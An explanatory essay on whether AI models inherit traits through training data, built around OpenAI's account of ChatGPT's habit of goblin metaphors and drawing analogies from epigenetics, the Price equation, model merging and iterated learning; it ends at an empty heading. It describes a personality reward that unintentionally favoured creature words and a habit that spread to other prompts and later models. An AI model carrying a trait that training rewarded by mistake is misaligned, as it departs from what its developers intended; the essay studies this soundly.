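# What Non-Genetic Inheritance Research Suggests About Traits Passed Between AI Models Through Data

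## How AI models and organisms pass on traits

Non-genetic inheritance is the passing of traits from parents to offspring by routes other than the DNA sequence. These routes include chemical marks that change how active a gene is, substances that reach an embryo from its mother, and behaviour that young animals learn from older ones. Biologists have studied them in microbes, plants and animals for decades, and still disagree about how much they matter for evolution.

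Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text, and earlier models wrote a growing share of that text. A later model can then pick up an earlier model's traits, meaning measurable tendencies in its behaviour, even though nobody copied the earlier model's internal numbers. One can treat training data as a second channel of inheritance, or treat a succession of models as something like a culture. Sceptics answer that ordinary machine learning explains the effects without ideas from biology.

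### The goblin habit

ChatGPT had begun to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a small and rather silly example of the kind of trait to be explained. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's account of why this happened.

OpenAI staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was much alarmed. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and staff looked at which users were getting responses with these words.

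ChatGPT let users pick a personality. For the "Nerdy" one, OpenAI used a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's words, to instruct the model to be a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train the model to play the personality well. In this method, a model writes many answers to a task, called rollouts, and a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers from which the model computes its next word, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same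 task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the rollouts with those words. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness but had unknowingly also rewarded mentions of these creatures.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to users who had never chosen Nerdy. Staff therefore tracked the rate of mentions over the course of training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

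Independent experiments make that conclusion plausible, but they also show that such leakage is not automatic. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training. To find out why, the researchers averaged each model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far each average was from the model's default. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when this distance was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other. Earlier training without a system prompt also made later habits spread more widely, even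 when it involved a different behaviour. Commercial models go through many such stages, which may partly explain why a reward given only to one personality also affected the model's behaviour outside it.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI's explanation has one more part, and it is the part that bears on inheritance. The company described a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin. Goblins then become more common in the rollouts. Staff reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model that trains on them produces the word more readily still. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more selective set of text. In the supervised kind, the training program shifts the weights to make a given set of example answers more likely.)

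The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for everything before it. OpenAI measured the rise in ChatGPT, the concentration in Nerdy, the tilt of the reward and the parallel rise during training. It also searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI inferred, but did not show, that training on these examples sustained the loop. It did not say how many examples there were or which model wrote them, and it did not report a comparison between two otherwise identical models, only one of which had trained on them.

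Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing that step, more or less by accident. A language model wrote their goblin examples after they told it to use the word in every answer, and the models they trained on those examples picked up the habit. Fine-tuning on another model's output can therefore pass the habit on. But every example in their set mentioned goblins, a far higher proportion than in company data with only an occasional goblin metaphor. To judge OpenAI's loop, one would need to know how much the effect shrinks as that proportion falls.

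OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company resorted to telling the model to stop. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

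### Which route did the habit take?

GPT-5.5 probably did not get its goblins from the weights of the model before it, which would be the most obvious route.

In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described how the company builds a model. Pre-training, the long first stage, produces a base model, the set of weights from which all further training starts. Reinforcement learning then gives the model practice at solving problems, and a last round of post-training shapes its behaviour and usability. Brockman called a forthcoming model, codenamed Spud, "a new base", and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified Spud as GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, none of the company's releases between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had started from a newly trained base. If that is right, GPT-5.5 was not made simply by training GPT-5.4's weights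 further.

GPT-5.5 could still have picked up the habit in several ways. Earlier models may have written the fine-tuning examples that mentioned goblins, as OpenAI's loop implies. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 directly with the Nerdy reward, since it had not yet discovered the problem when training began. Or the pre-training data may have included web pages containing ChatGPT output that mentioned goblins. OpenAI's published evidence does not show which of these happened.

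Synthetic data is model-written text used to train a model. The model that writes the text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Training a student to imitate its teacher's outputs is called distillation. A chain of models in which each generates training data for the next is a lineage. One hazard of synthetic data is model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety after repeated rounds of training on model output.

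Lineages come in two pure types. In a restarted lineage, every generation begins from the same base model, so only data passes down. In a continued lineage, each generation also keeps its predecessor's weights. If a trait survives five generations of a continued lineage, we learn little about the data, because the weights alone could have carried the trait. If it survives five generations of a restarted lineage and the base model never had it, then either it came through the data or something in the training produced it afresh each time. The move to GPT-5.5 fits neither type, since OpenAI seems to have replaced the base model while reusing some of the data and possibly some of the rewards. Real products will often fit neither type, but experiments can be designed to fit one.

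### DNA, epigenetic marks, parental effects and social learning

Biologists distinguish heredity from inheritance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012), heredity is a reliable resemblance between parents and offspring, and inheritance is the causal process that accounts for it. OpenAI saw that GPT-5.5 shared GPT-5.4's goblin trait and inferred that the newer model had inherited it, but whether it did is still an open question.

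The most familiar way organisms pass on traits is through DNA, a long double-stranded molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit. The order of the units is the DNA sequence, and a gene is a stretch of it that cells can use to make RNA and, in many cases, a protein. Before a cell divides, each strand serves as a template for a new partner strand, so both daughter cells receive the whole sequence. Because any position can hold any of the four units and the sequence can be very long, DNA can store a practically unlimited range of variants. It also carries variants that have no visible effect in the parent.

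A nerve cell and a liver cell in one body have essentially the same DNA but differ in which genes are active. Epigenetic marks help maintain this difference. These marks are small chemical groups attached to the DNA, changes to the proteins it winds around, and short RNA molecules that can silence genes. When a cell divides, dedicated machinery copies one of these marks, DNA methylation, along with the sequence, while the cell seems to rebuild some of the others from partial traces. Epigenetic inheritance is the transmission of differences in gene activity without any change in the DNA sequence. It happens constantly between the cells of one body, but transmission from parent to child is harder to achieve and to demonstrate. Most epigenetic systems can also hold only a limited set of states.

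A parental effect is simpler. It occurs when a parent's condition or surroundings change how its offspring develop, whether or not the change passes to later generations. For example, molecules from a mother's diet can cross the placenta and influence what her young later like to eat.

Social learning needs no bodily link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blue tits and great tits that began opening milk bottles. The habit spread as birds found bottles already open or met experienced birds feeding from them. Behaviour can therefore pass to neighbours as well as offspring, but an animal has to perform it before another can acquire it. That condition fits the goblins well enough, though it fits less well with subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait.

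Philosophers of biology call a route between generations a channel, and distinguish it from the way information is stored and copied along that route. In those terms, copying a file of weights and training on a predecessor's text are different channels between models. Applying biological labels to them requires care, though, because epigenetic marks leave the DNA sequence unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on a teacher's text changes the student's weights.

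### Counting the generations

Generations can also resemble each other because the same cause acted on all of them, and in mammals this happens more easily than one might expect. Biologists number the generations, starting with F0 for the animal exposed to a toxin, a famine or some other stress, then F1 for its offspring, F2 for its grandoffspring, and so on.

A toxin in a pregnant female's blood can reach the embryo she carries (F1) and the germ cells already in that embryo, which later form the eggs or sperm that produce F2. Because one exposure can reach all three generations, an effect in the grandoffspring may just be direct damage. F3 is the first generation that the toxin never reached. In a male, the toxin can reach only him and the germ cells that will form his offspring, so F2 is the first unexposed generation. *The role of epigenetics in multi‐generational transmission of asthma*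 points out that the same is true for a female exposed before pregnancy.

| Generation | Exposure of a pregnant female | Exposure of a male, or of a female before pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Direct contact | Direct contact |
| F1 | Contact as an embryo | Contact as a germ cell |
| F2 | Contact as a germ cell inside the embryo | First generation without contact |
| F3 | First generation without contact | No contact |

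An effect counts as transgenerational only if it appears in a generation that the original stress did not reach directly. Otherwise it is intergenerational, or parental. *Non-genetic inheritance via the male germline in mammals* warns that biologists have often used the two terms interchangeably, so a claim of transgenerational inheritance in an older paper may describe offspring that were directly exposed. The distinction rests on whether the evidence can rule out direct exposure, not on a difference in mechanism. According to *Do Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance and Immune System Development Share Common Epigenetic Processes?*, many effects of both kinds have mechanisms in common.

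Tracking direct exposure is useful for models too. In the goblin case, the exposure is the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.4 trained with this reward, and GPT-5.5 may have as well. If so, GPT-5.5's goblins could be a direct effect of the reward and not evidence of inheritance. A clean test would need a model trained without the reward, from a base without the habit, on unfiltered text from its predecessors. OpenAI removed the reward and the data full of creature references together, which was sensible for the product but left no generation in which the data alone could have passed on the habit.

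### Fragile, persistent, reversible, cumulative

Once a trait does pass, people tend to ask whether it is "stable", and the word covers several different things.

A trait is fragile if small changes in conditions stop it from being passed on. The conditions might be the student's base model, the wording of a prompt or the share of the data from the teacher. Fragility concerns a single step from one generation to the next.

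A trait is persistent if it survives many steps. Persistence depends on retention, the fraction of the trait's strength that survives each step. If retention is 0.95, about 77% of the original strength is left after five steps; if it is 0.5, about 3% is left. A persistent trait can still be fragile. For example, a trait that passes only between models with the same base is fragile because a change of base would end it, but it might last indefinitely in a restarted lineage, where the base never changes. Conversely, a trait could pass under almost any conditions but fade to nothing within a few steps.

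A trait is reversible if someone can remove it, which depends on where they need to remove it from. The Codex instruction suppressed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins but didn't remove the tendency from its weights. OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who wanted the goblins back. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of the creatures in ChatGPT, largely because it withdrew the prompt that encouraged them. Filtering the training data was aimed at later models and didn't change those already trained on it. A trait can also remain reversible after persisting for a long time. The fungus *Candida albicans* switches between two forms that differ in appearance, mating and preferred host tissue. Its cells pass on their current form for many generations but can still switch back.

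A trait is cumulative if later generations build on earlier gains. This is easy to confuse with amplification, an increase in a trait's strength from one generation to the next. Goblin mentions increased from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without any improvement on earlier gains, which looks like amplification, though the cause is uncertain. A problem-solving method would be cumulative if each model inherited it from the last and improved it. Some evolutionary theorists hold that cumulative change needs a system with an unlimited repertoire of variants, such as DNA or human language, rather than a single epigenetic switch.

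## The case for counting training data as a second channel of inheritance

For most of the twentieth century, biologists treated DNA as the only channel of inheritance that mattered for evolution. Researchers who now want to count other channels accept that DNA is central, but they argue that a theory with only one channel misses some of the resemblance between parents and offspring, and so can mispredict how a population will change. Anyone who thinks a model inherits through its training data as well as its weights can make much the same argument.

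### Inheritance beyond DNA

The biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb divide inheritance into genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Symbolic inheritance is mainly human language. Like DNA, language has units that recombine into a practically unlimited range of messages, and it can carry information that the carrier never acts on, as when someone passes on a recipe without ever having cooked it. Jablonka and Lamb argue that natural selection can act on variation in any of the four systems, even when the DNA stays the same. Epigenetic changes arise more often than mutations, frequently in response to the environment, so they may be more likely to be useful than random changes.

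Danchin, Pocheville and Huneman (2019), in *Early in life effects and heredity*, put the case in terms of measurement. Geneticists usually split the variation in a trait into a part due to genes and a part due to the environment. Danchin and colleagues split it in three:

$$V_P = V_G + V_{TNG} + V_{NT}$$

$V_P$ is all the variation in the trait, $V_G$ is the variation due to DNA, $V_{TNG}$ is the variation that parents transmit by other means, and $V_{NT}$ is the variation that they do not transmit. Ordinary heritability is $V_G$ as a share of $V_P$. Inclusive heritability is $V_G + V_{TNG}$ as a share of $V_P$.

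The agouti mouse shows why the extra term can matter. Mice of one inbred strain that carry the "viable yellow" version of the agouti gene are genetically almost identical, yet their coats range from yellow through mottled to brown. The gene sits next to a transposable element, a type of DNA sequence that can copy itself into new places in the genome. If this element is active, it keeps the agouti gene switched on throughout the body, and the mouse grows up yellow and prone to obesity. If the mouse's cells silence the element early in development, the mouse is brown.

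Brown mothers have more brown pups than yellow mothers do, so coat colour is not set entirely afresh in each mouse. In 1999, geneticists transferred embryos to foster mothers to find out whether the womb explained the difference. It did not, and they concluded that the silenced state sometimes survives passage through the egg. Since the mice hardly differ in their DNA, $V_G$ is close to zero and so is ordinary heritability. A breeder who looked only at DNA would wrongly expect brown and yellow mothers to have the same mix of pups.

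Bonduriansky and Day (2018), in *Extended Heredity*, likewise challenged the assumption that genes alone carry biological information between generations. They had given part of their reasoning in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance* (Day and Bonduriansky, 2011), where they pointed out that genes do nothing on their own. Every organism also inherits what they called "interpretive machinery", the substances, cell structures and circumstances that affect how its genes work. Many biologists had ignored this machinery because they assumed it was the same in every individual, or that any differences in it came from differences in genes. If either were true, tracking the genes would be enough. A second channel is therefore worth counting only if it varies independently of the first, as it does in agouti mice.

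### A model's text as part of its behaviour

In the obvious analogy, weights correspond to DNA. They are the high-fidelity channel, since a computer can copy them without error. Training data is the second channel and is usually less faithful. The analogy is loose, since training on data changes the weights themselves, but the argument for a second channel does not need a close match.

Day and Bonduriansky defined non-genetic inheritance as the transmission to offspring of some element of the parent's phenotype (its observable traits) or environment. The text a model writes is a product of its behaviour, so training a student model on that text meets the definition.

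Training data also varies independently of weights. The goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues passed on came from an instruction to the teacher, so someone who inspected only the teacher's weights could have missed it. Prompts, filters and scoring rules can change what a teacher passes on without changing its weights.

Rats offer a closer parallel than agouti mice do. In experiments that Danchin and colleagues describe, researchers regularly removed female pups from their mothers' care. The pups developed heavy methylation near the genes for certain hormone receptors, which silenced those genes. As adults, they did not respond normally to their own hormones and neglected their pups, whose receptor genes then went silent too. The mother's behaviour recreates the methylation in each generation, without the methylation passing directly from mother to daughter. Similarly, text from a teacher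 model leads the training program to produce student weights that give similar behaviour, although the text does not carry the teacher's weights.

Very few authors have applied epigenetics to lineages of AI models, and the idea that training data corresponds to epigenetic marks has no established group of advocates. *Epigenetic opportunities for Evolutionary Computation* (Yuen, Ezard and Sobey, 2021) identifies epigenetic inheritance as a gap in computing, but it concerns search algorithms that breed candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best. Those solutions do not learn from text produced by other solutions. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) is closer to the present question because it treats both weights and data as things that models inherit. Its tools, however, come from population genetics, the mathematics of how variants spread through a population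 or disappear from it, and not from epigenetics. The second-channel view of models is therefore mostly an inference from arguments about organisms.

### The Price equation

Anyone who counts two channels needs a way to add up their effects. The American scientist George Price published a suitable equation in 1970. Its simplest form is:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, z)}{\bar{W}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(W\,\Delta z)}{\bar{W}}$$

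$z$ is a parent's trait score, $W$ is its number of offspring, and a bar over a letter means the average across all parents. The left side is the change in the average score from one generation to the next.

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(W, z)$, is positive when parents with high scores leave more offspring than parents with low scores. Dividing it by the average number of offspring gives the effect of selection. The other fraction gives the effect of imperfect transmission. In it, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's score and the average score of its offspring. Multiplying by $W$ gives more weight to parents with many offspring, and $\mathrm{E}$ takes the average over parents.

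Suppose four models have trait scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 stands for a strong habit of mentioning goblins. A developer builds the next training set by drawing 1, 1, 3 and 3 parts from them, and we count each part as one offspring. Retention is 0.6, so each offspring of a model that scores 1 has a score of 0.6, and each offspring of a model that scores 0 has a score of 0.

The average of $z$ is 0.5 and the average of $W$ is 2, so the product of the averages is 1. The average of $W$ times $z$ is 1.5, which makes the covariance 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Dividing by 2 gives a selection effect of 0.25, so selection alone would raise the mean score from 0.50 to 0.75.

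For transmission, $\Delta z$ is −0.4 for each of the two models with the habit and 0 for the others. The average of $W$ times $\Delta z$ is −0.6, and dividing by 2 gives −0.30, so the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.45.

So the habit weakens slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45, even though three-quarters of the data came from models that had it. A retention of two-thirds would have kept it at 0.50, and a retention of 0.8 would have raised it to 0.60. The actual retention is 0.6, but someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that nine-tenths of the habit survives each step, because the developer's choice of data offsets most of the loss.

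The example assumes that each part of the data affects the next model in proportion to its size, which may not be true of real training. The equation is also an accounting identity, so it can divide any change into selection and transmission once the quantities are measured, but it cannot predict how much of a trait a student will retain.

Day and Bonduriansky extended it by writing one equation for a genetic value, $g$, and another for a non-genetic value, $h$. The equation for $h$ is:

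$$\bar{W}\,\Delta \bar{h} = \mathrm{Cov}(W, h) + \mathrm{E}(b\,\Delta h^{b}) + \mathrm{E}(p\,\Delta h^{p})$$

They split $W$ into $b$, the number of surviving offspring, and $p$, the probability that the parent survives to the next time step. The $b$ term covers changes between parent and offspring, as before. The $p$ term covers changes within parents that live on. This term is normally zero for genes, which stay the same through life, but often not for non-genetic traits. An older model that is still in service and producing text would count as a surviving parent. Its weights may stay fixed while a new system prompt changes what it writes.

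The two equations are also linked. If parents with a favoured value of $g$ tend to share some value of $h$, then selection on $g$ also favours that value of $h$. In the example, the two models with the goblin habit might share a base model that is good at writing code, and the developer might have taken three parts from each for that reason. The selection effect on the goblin habit would still be 0.25, even though the developer didn't choose the models for that habit.

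### Merging weights

A model can also inherit weights from several parents. In model merging, developers combine the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. Gilestro compares merging to sexual reproduction, and retraining on a single predecessor's output to asexual reproduction.

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring are an average of their parents, each cross halves a rare advantage, so the advantage soon vanishes. Genes avoid this problem because they are passed on intact or not at all. In Gilestro's simulations, a student trained on the averaged outputs of several parents does face it. With ten parents, for example, a rare ability is ten times more likely to be somewhere in the mixture but also ten times more dilute, and its chance of survival is no better than with one parent chosen at random. Averaging weights is not mathematically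 the same as averaging outputs, but it dilutes in a similar way because a change that only one of ten parents carries shrinks to a tenth of its size.

Gilestro then merged real language models. Each of the three specialists was the same base model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on one family of tasks. On easy tasks, the merged models were more accurate than any of their parents, scoring 0.65 against 0.59 with a small base model and 0.87 against 0.81 with a larger one. On hard tasks, averaging the larger model's specialists gave 0.41, the same as the best specialist alone, while sending each question to the right specialist gave 0.50. Dilution does little harm when the base model can nearly do the tasks already, and more when the specialists have skills that it lacks.

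Repeated merging went much worse. Gilestro ran three lineages for six generations, teaching each one new skill per generation. Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary from another lineage every time ended with an average accuracy of 0.27, while lineages that never merged reached about 0.80. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back gave 0.66. Gilestro also tested a setup in which merges that did not help could be rejected. Based on biological theory, Gilestro expected rejections to become more frequent as partners ran out of new skills to offer. They did, but further experiments showed that this happened whether or not partners had anything new to offer. Population genetics was useful here as a source of testable predictions, though some of them failed.

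In a last experiment, the damage from merging two models depended more on what they had learned from their data than on how far apart their weights had drifted. Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists. In some pairs the two parents had learned contradictory conventions, in others they had only trained for longer on different tasks, and in the rest they shared training data without any conflict. Most of the damage fell on the conflicting pairs. The damage tracked how often two parents confidently disagreed about the same questions, but not the distance between their weights, although 39 pairs were too few to rank the individual measures reliably.

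### Recording where the data came from

If data is a channel of inheritance, developers should record a model's data ancestry as well as the origin of its weights. For each batch of model-written text, they would record the model that wrote it, the prompt, any filter or scoring rule used to decide which answers to keep, and the batch's share of the training set.

These are largely the quantities used in the Price equation. Each teacher's share of the data gives $W$. A test of the teacher gives $z$, if the testers use the prompt under which it wrote the data, and a test of the student helps establish $\Delta z$. Without the shares, a developer cannot tell whether a habit grew because students retain it well or because the training set happened to contain more data from teachers that had it.

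The goblins show why it helps to record which models wrote a model's training data. If GPT-5.5 did start from a new base model, a family tree of weights would show no link to GPT-5.4, and only such a record for its fine-tuning examples could reveal one. The record would always have gaps, because nobody can reliably identify the author of every web page in a pre-training set. It would be more practical for the synthetic data that companies generate themselves, because they know from the start which model wrote it.

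### Is a short-lived channel worth counting?

Charlesworth, Barton and Charlesworth (2017), in *The sources of adaptive variation*, gave perhaps the best-known reply to biologists who want to extend the concept of inheritance. They accepted that epigenetic inheritance exists but doubted that it contributes much to adaptation, partly because so much of it is unstable.

In plants, the methylation of a given site changes at a rate of about one in 10,000 per generation, some 5,000 times the rate at which the DNA sequence changes. Charlesworth and colleagues calculated that even at this rate, a methylated variant with a 1% advantage could spread to 99% of the population. But they argue that most methylation sites are probably irrelevant to fitness, because if the sites mattered much to survival, such frequent changes would do a lot of harm and selection should have reduced the rate.

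Charlesworth and colleagues also examined 252 natural trait differences that geneticists had traced to small regions of the genome. Researchers had found accompanying DNA differences in 184 of them, and only one looked potentially epigenetic. Even a favourite example of epigenetic inheritance, a toadflax with oddly shaped flowers, depends partly on DNA. Its flowers change when methylation silences a gene, which happens only in plants with two copies of a nearby DNA variant. Charlesworth and colleagues added that the most convincing cases in animals involve repetitive DNA. The agouti mouse is one such case, since its coat depends on a transposable element, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary genes.

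They also saw no need for a new theory, because population genetics already covers any stably inherited variant, whether or not a change in DNA sequence causes it. To persuade them otherwise, someone would have to show that an environment regularly induces useful heritable changes, that these changes spread without natural selection, and that they last for many generations after the environment changes back.

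Danchin and colleagues answer the objection that non-genetic inheritance is unstable by arguing that reversibility is a strength, because conditions change. Some mothers pass their young antibodies against the parasites currently around them, and stop once those parasites disappear. A trait fixed in DNA could not adjust so quickly. The best degree of fidelity therefore depends on how long conditions last, and even a short-lived trait can keep a population going until a more stable variant arises. Day and Bonduriansky had already argued that what matters is whether non-genetic inheritance can influence the course of evolution, even if it cannot drive evolution by itself. Dairy farming, for example, spread as a cultural practice, and in populations that kept cattle it favoured a genetic variant that lets adults digest fresh milk.

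This shows that a less stable channel can matter, but not how often epigenetic inheritance has mattered, which is what Charlesworth and colleagues wanted to know. The disagreement over theory is smaller than it looks, because Day and Bonduriansky's framework extends the equation Price published in 1970. One can therefore count a second channel without discarding population genetics.

Instability is a weaker objection for AI models than for organisms. A developer releasing a model cares whether it has inherited an unwanted trait from its predecessor, even if the trait would fade within three generations. Charlesworth and colleagues also excluded cultural transmission from their argument, and text that one model writes and another trains on has at least as much in common with culture as with methylation. Their point about theory applies better to AI models. Treating data as a channel gives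 developers a reason to measure and record what it transmits, but does not imply any mechanism beyond ordinary training.

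## The case for treating model lineages as cultural transmission

A student model trained on a teacher's text has to learn for itself whatever ability or habit produced that text. Children learn to speak similarly. They hear sentences but not the grammar in their parents' heads, so each child has to work out a grammar. For this reason, many researchers think model lineages resemble cultural transmission more closely than the inheritance of epigenetic marks.

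Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, define culture at its simplest as information that passes between individuals through social learning. They note that, unlike in genetic inheritance, a person can have any number of cultural parents, can learn from people of the same age, and can change a belief or technique many times in one life. Models that train on text fit this description fairly well. For example, one training set can mix the output of many models, including a competitor's current model. Borg and colleagues also point out that humans may be biologically prepared for language, but only exposure decides whether a child speaks English, Farsi or Korean. A base model can likewise pick up many habits, and its training text helps determine which.

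Treating model lineages as cultural transmission lets researchers draw on a body of theory about what happens to information as it passes through a long chain of learners. It does not imply that the inheritor benefits. When conditions change, a population that relies too much on copying may do no better than one that does not copy at all (Rogers' paradox), and cumulative culture requires more than transmission.

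### Alien languages

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of a previous learner. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced a computer model of this process in 2001. The first learner sees some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new utterances. Each later learner does the same but sees only the utterances of the learner before it, and no learner tries to improve the language.

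Kirby and colleagues later ran chains of this kind with people, in experiments that Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*. Participants learned an "alien" language with a word for each of a set of scenes of moving coloured shapes. The words began as random strings of letters. Each participant's answers became the next one's lessons, and within a few generations a handful of words had taken over. Everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", for example. The language became easy to learn but not much use, since the names didn't distinguish a red square from a blue circle.

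In a second experiment, whenever several scenes shared a word, the researchers deleted all but one of those scenes from the next participant's lessons. Words with meaningful parts then appeared. For example, names for blue objects started with "l-", and names for bouncing objects ended in "-plo". Linguists call such a language compositional, because the meaning of the whole comes from the meanings of the parts.

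Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, attribute this structure to a bottleneck. A learner hears only a small sample of a language. The learner can infer a regular system from a few examples but has to hear each arbitrary name to learn it, so the regular parts of a language are passed on more often.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. They assumed that learners follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

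$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, such as a language, and $d$ is the data the learner sees. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before any data. $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(d)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. The result, $P(h \mid d)$, is the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes some languages easier to learn than others, including limits on memory and experience from other domains.

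Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.7. Each learner sees a single datum, which points to the teacher's hypothesis with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. The learner then adopts each hypothesis with its posterior probability.

If the datum points to A, the posterior for A is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95. If it points to B, the posterior for A is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. A teacher who holds A produces the first kind of datum nine times in ten, so the pupil adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.88. The pupil of a teacher who holds B adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or about 0.28.

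| Steps from the first teacher | Probability of A if the first teacher held A | Probability of A if the first teacher held B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both columns end at 0.7, which is the prior. At that point, chains move from A to B at a rate of 0.7 × 0.12 and from B to A at a rate of 0.3 × 0.28, both of which equal 0.084. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains also converge to the prior with any number of hypotheses, provided that a chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. The first teacher's data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

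The second column of the table is relevant to model lineages because A was absent at the start and rose to 0.7, although nobody rewarded it or selected the learners who held it. In the Price equation, the whole rise counts as transmission, not selection. Retention here applies to a trait's distance from the prior, which shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, so a trait that starts out rarer than the prior predicts becomes more common as it is passed down.

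Giving each learner more data slows this down but doesn't change where the chain ends up. If each learner in the example saw three data points instead of one, the distance would shrink to 0.89 of its size at each step, and a chain that began with B would still be at about 0.49 after ten steps. The Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography lists a proof that, for languages with *n* yes-or-no features, the number of generations needed grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Chazelle and Wang (2016) found in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that stopping the slide altogether takes a slight, steady increase in how long each learner trains.

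### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends on how learners choose. If learners in the example always adopted the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling, they would adopt whichever hypothesis their one datum favored. They would be wrong a tenth of the time in either direction and would end up split evenly between A and B, so the prior of 0.7 would have no effect. If the prior were 0.95, no single datum could outweigh it, and every learner would adopt A. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis, so language models may normally learn this way.

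They also tested Kirby's idea about the bottleneck. In their simulation, learners chose among four compositional languages and 256 arbitrary ones. When learners sampled, compositional languages became common only if the prior already favoured them, however many utterances each learner heard. A bottleneck could therefore move a chain towards the learners' prior faster, but it could not create a preference for structure that they lacked. When learners instead chose the most probable language, the amount of data affected the outcome.

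The proof also assumes that all the learners have the same prior. A restarted lineage comes close to meeting this assumption, but in a continued lineage each round of training changes the prior for the next, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. In a restarted lineage, then, a goblin habit that the base model does not favour should fade once the reward is gone, even if each student retains most of it. A habit that the base model does favour could return even after someone had filtered it out of one generation's data.

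Language models do not consult Bayes' rule, of course. Jarvis and colleagues show that something very similar happens without it. They studied the simplest kind of neural network, with one layer of weights. Each generation started from weights close to zero and trained for a short time on its predecessor's outputs. If $\pi_G$ is how strongly generation $G$ has learned some pattern in the language, their result comes to:

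$$\pi_G = r\,\pi_{G-1} + (1 - r)\,\pi_0$$

$\pi_0$ is the strength of the pattern in an untrained network, and $r$ is a fraction that rises towards 1 with longer training. With $r$ at 0.6 and $\pi_0$ at 0.7, this equation gives the table above. In the actual network $\pi_0$ is close to zero, so the language gradually disappears. Deeper networks, by contrast, learn strong patterns well before weak ones, so a short training run can keep the compositional part of a language and lose the irregular part.

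### Copying and attraction

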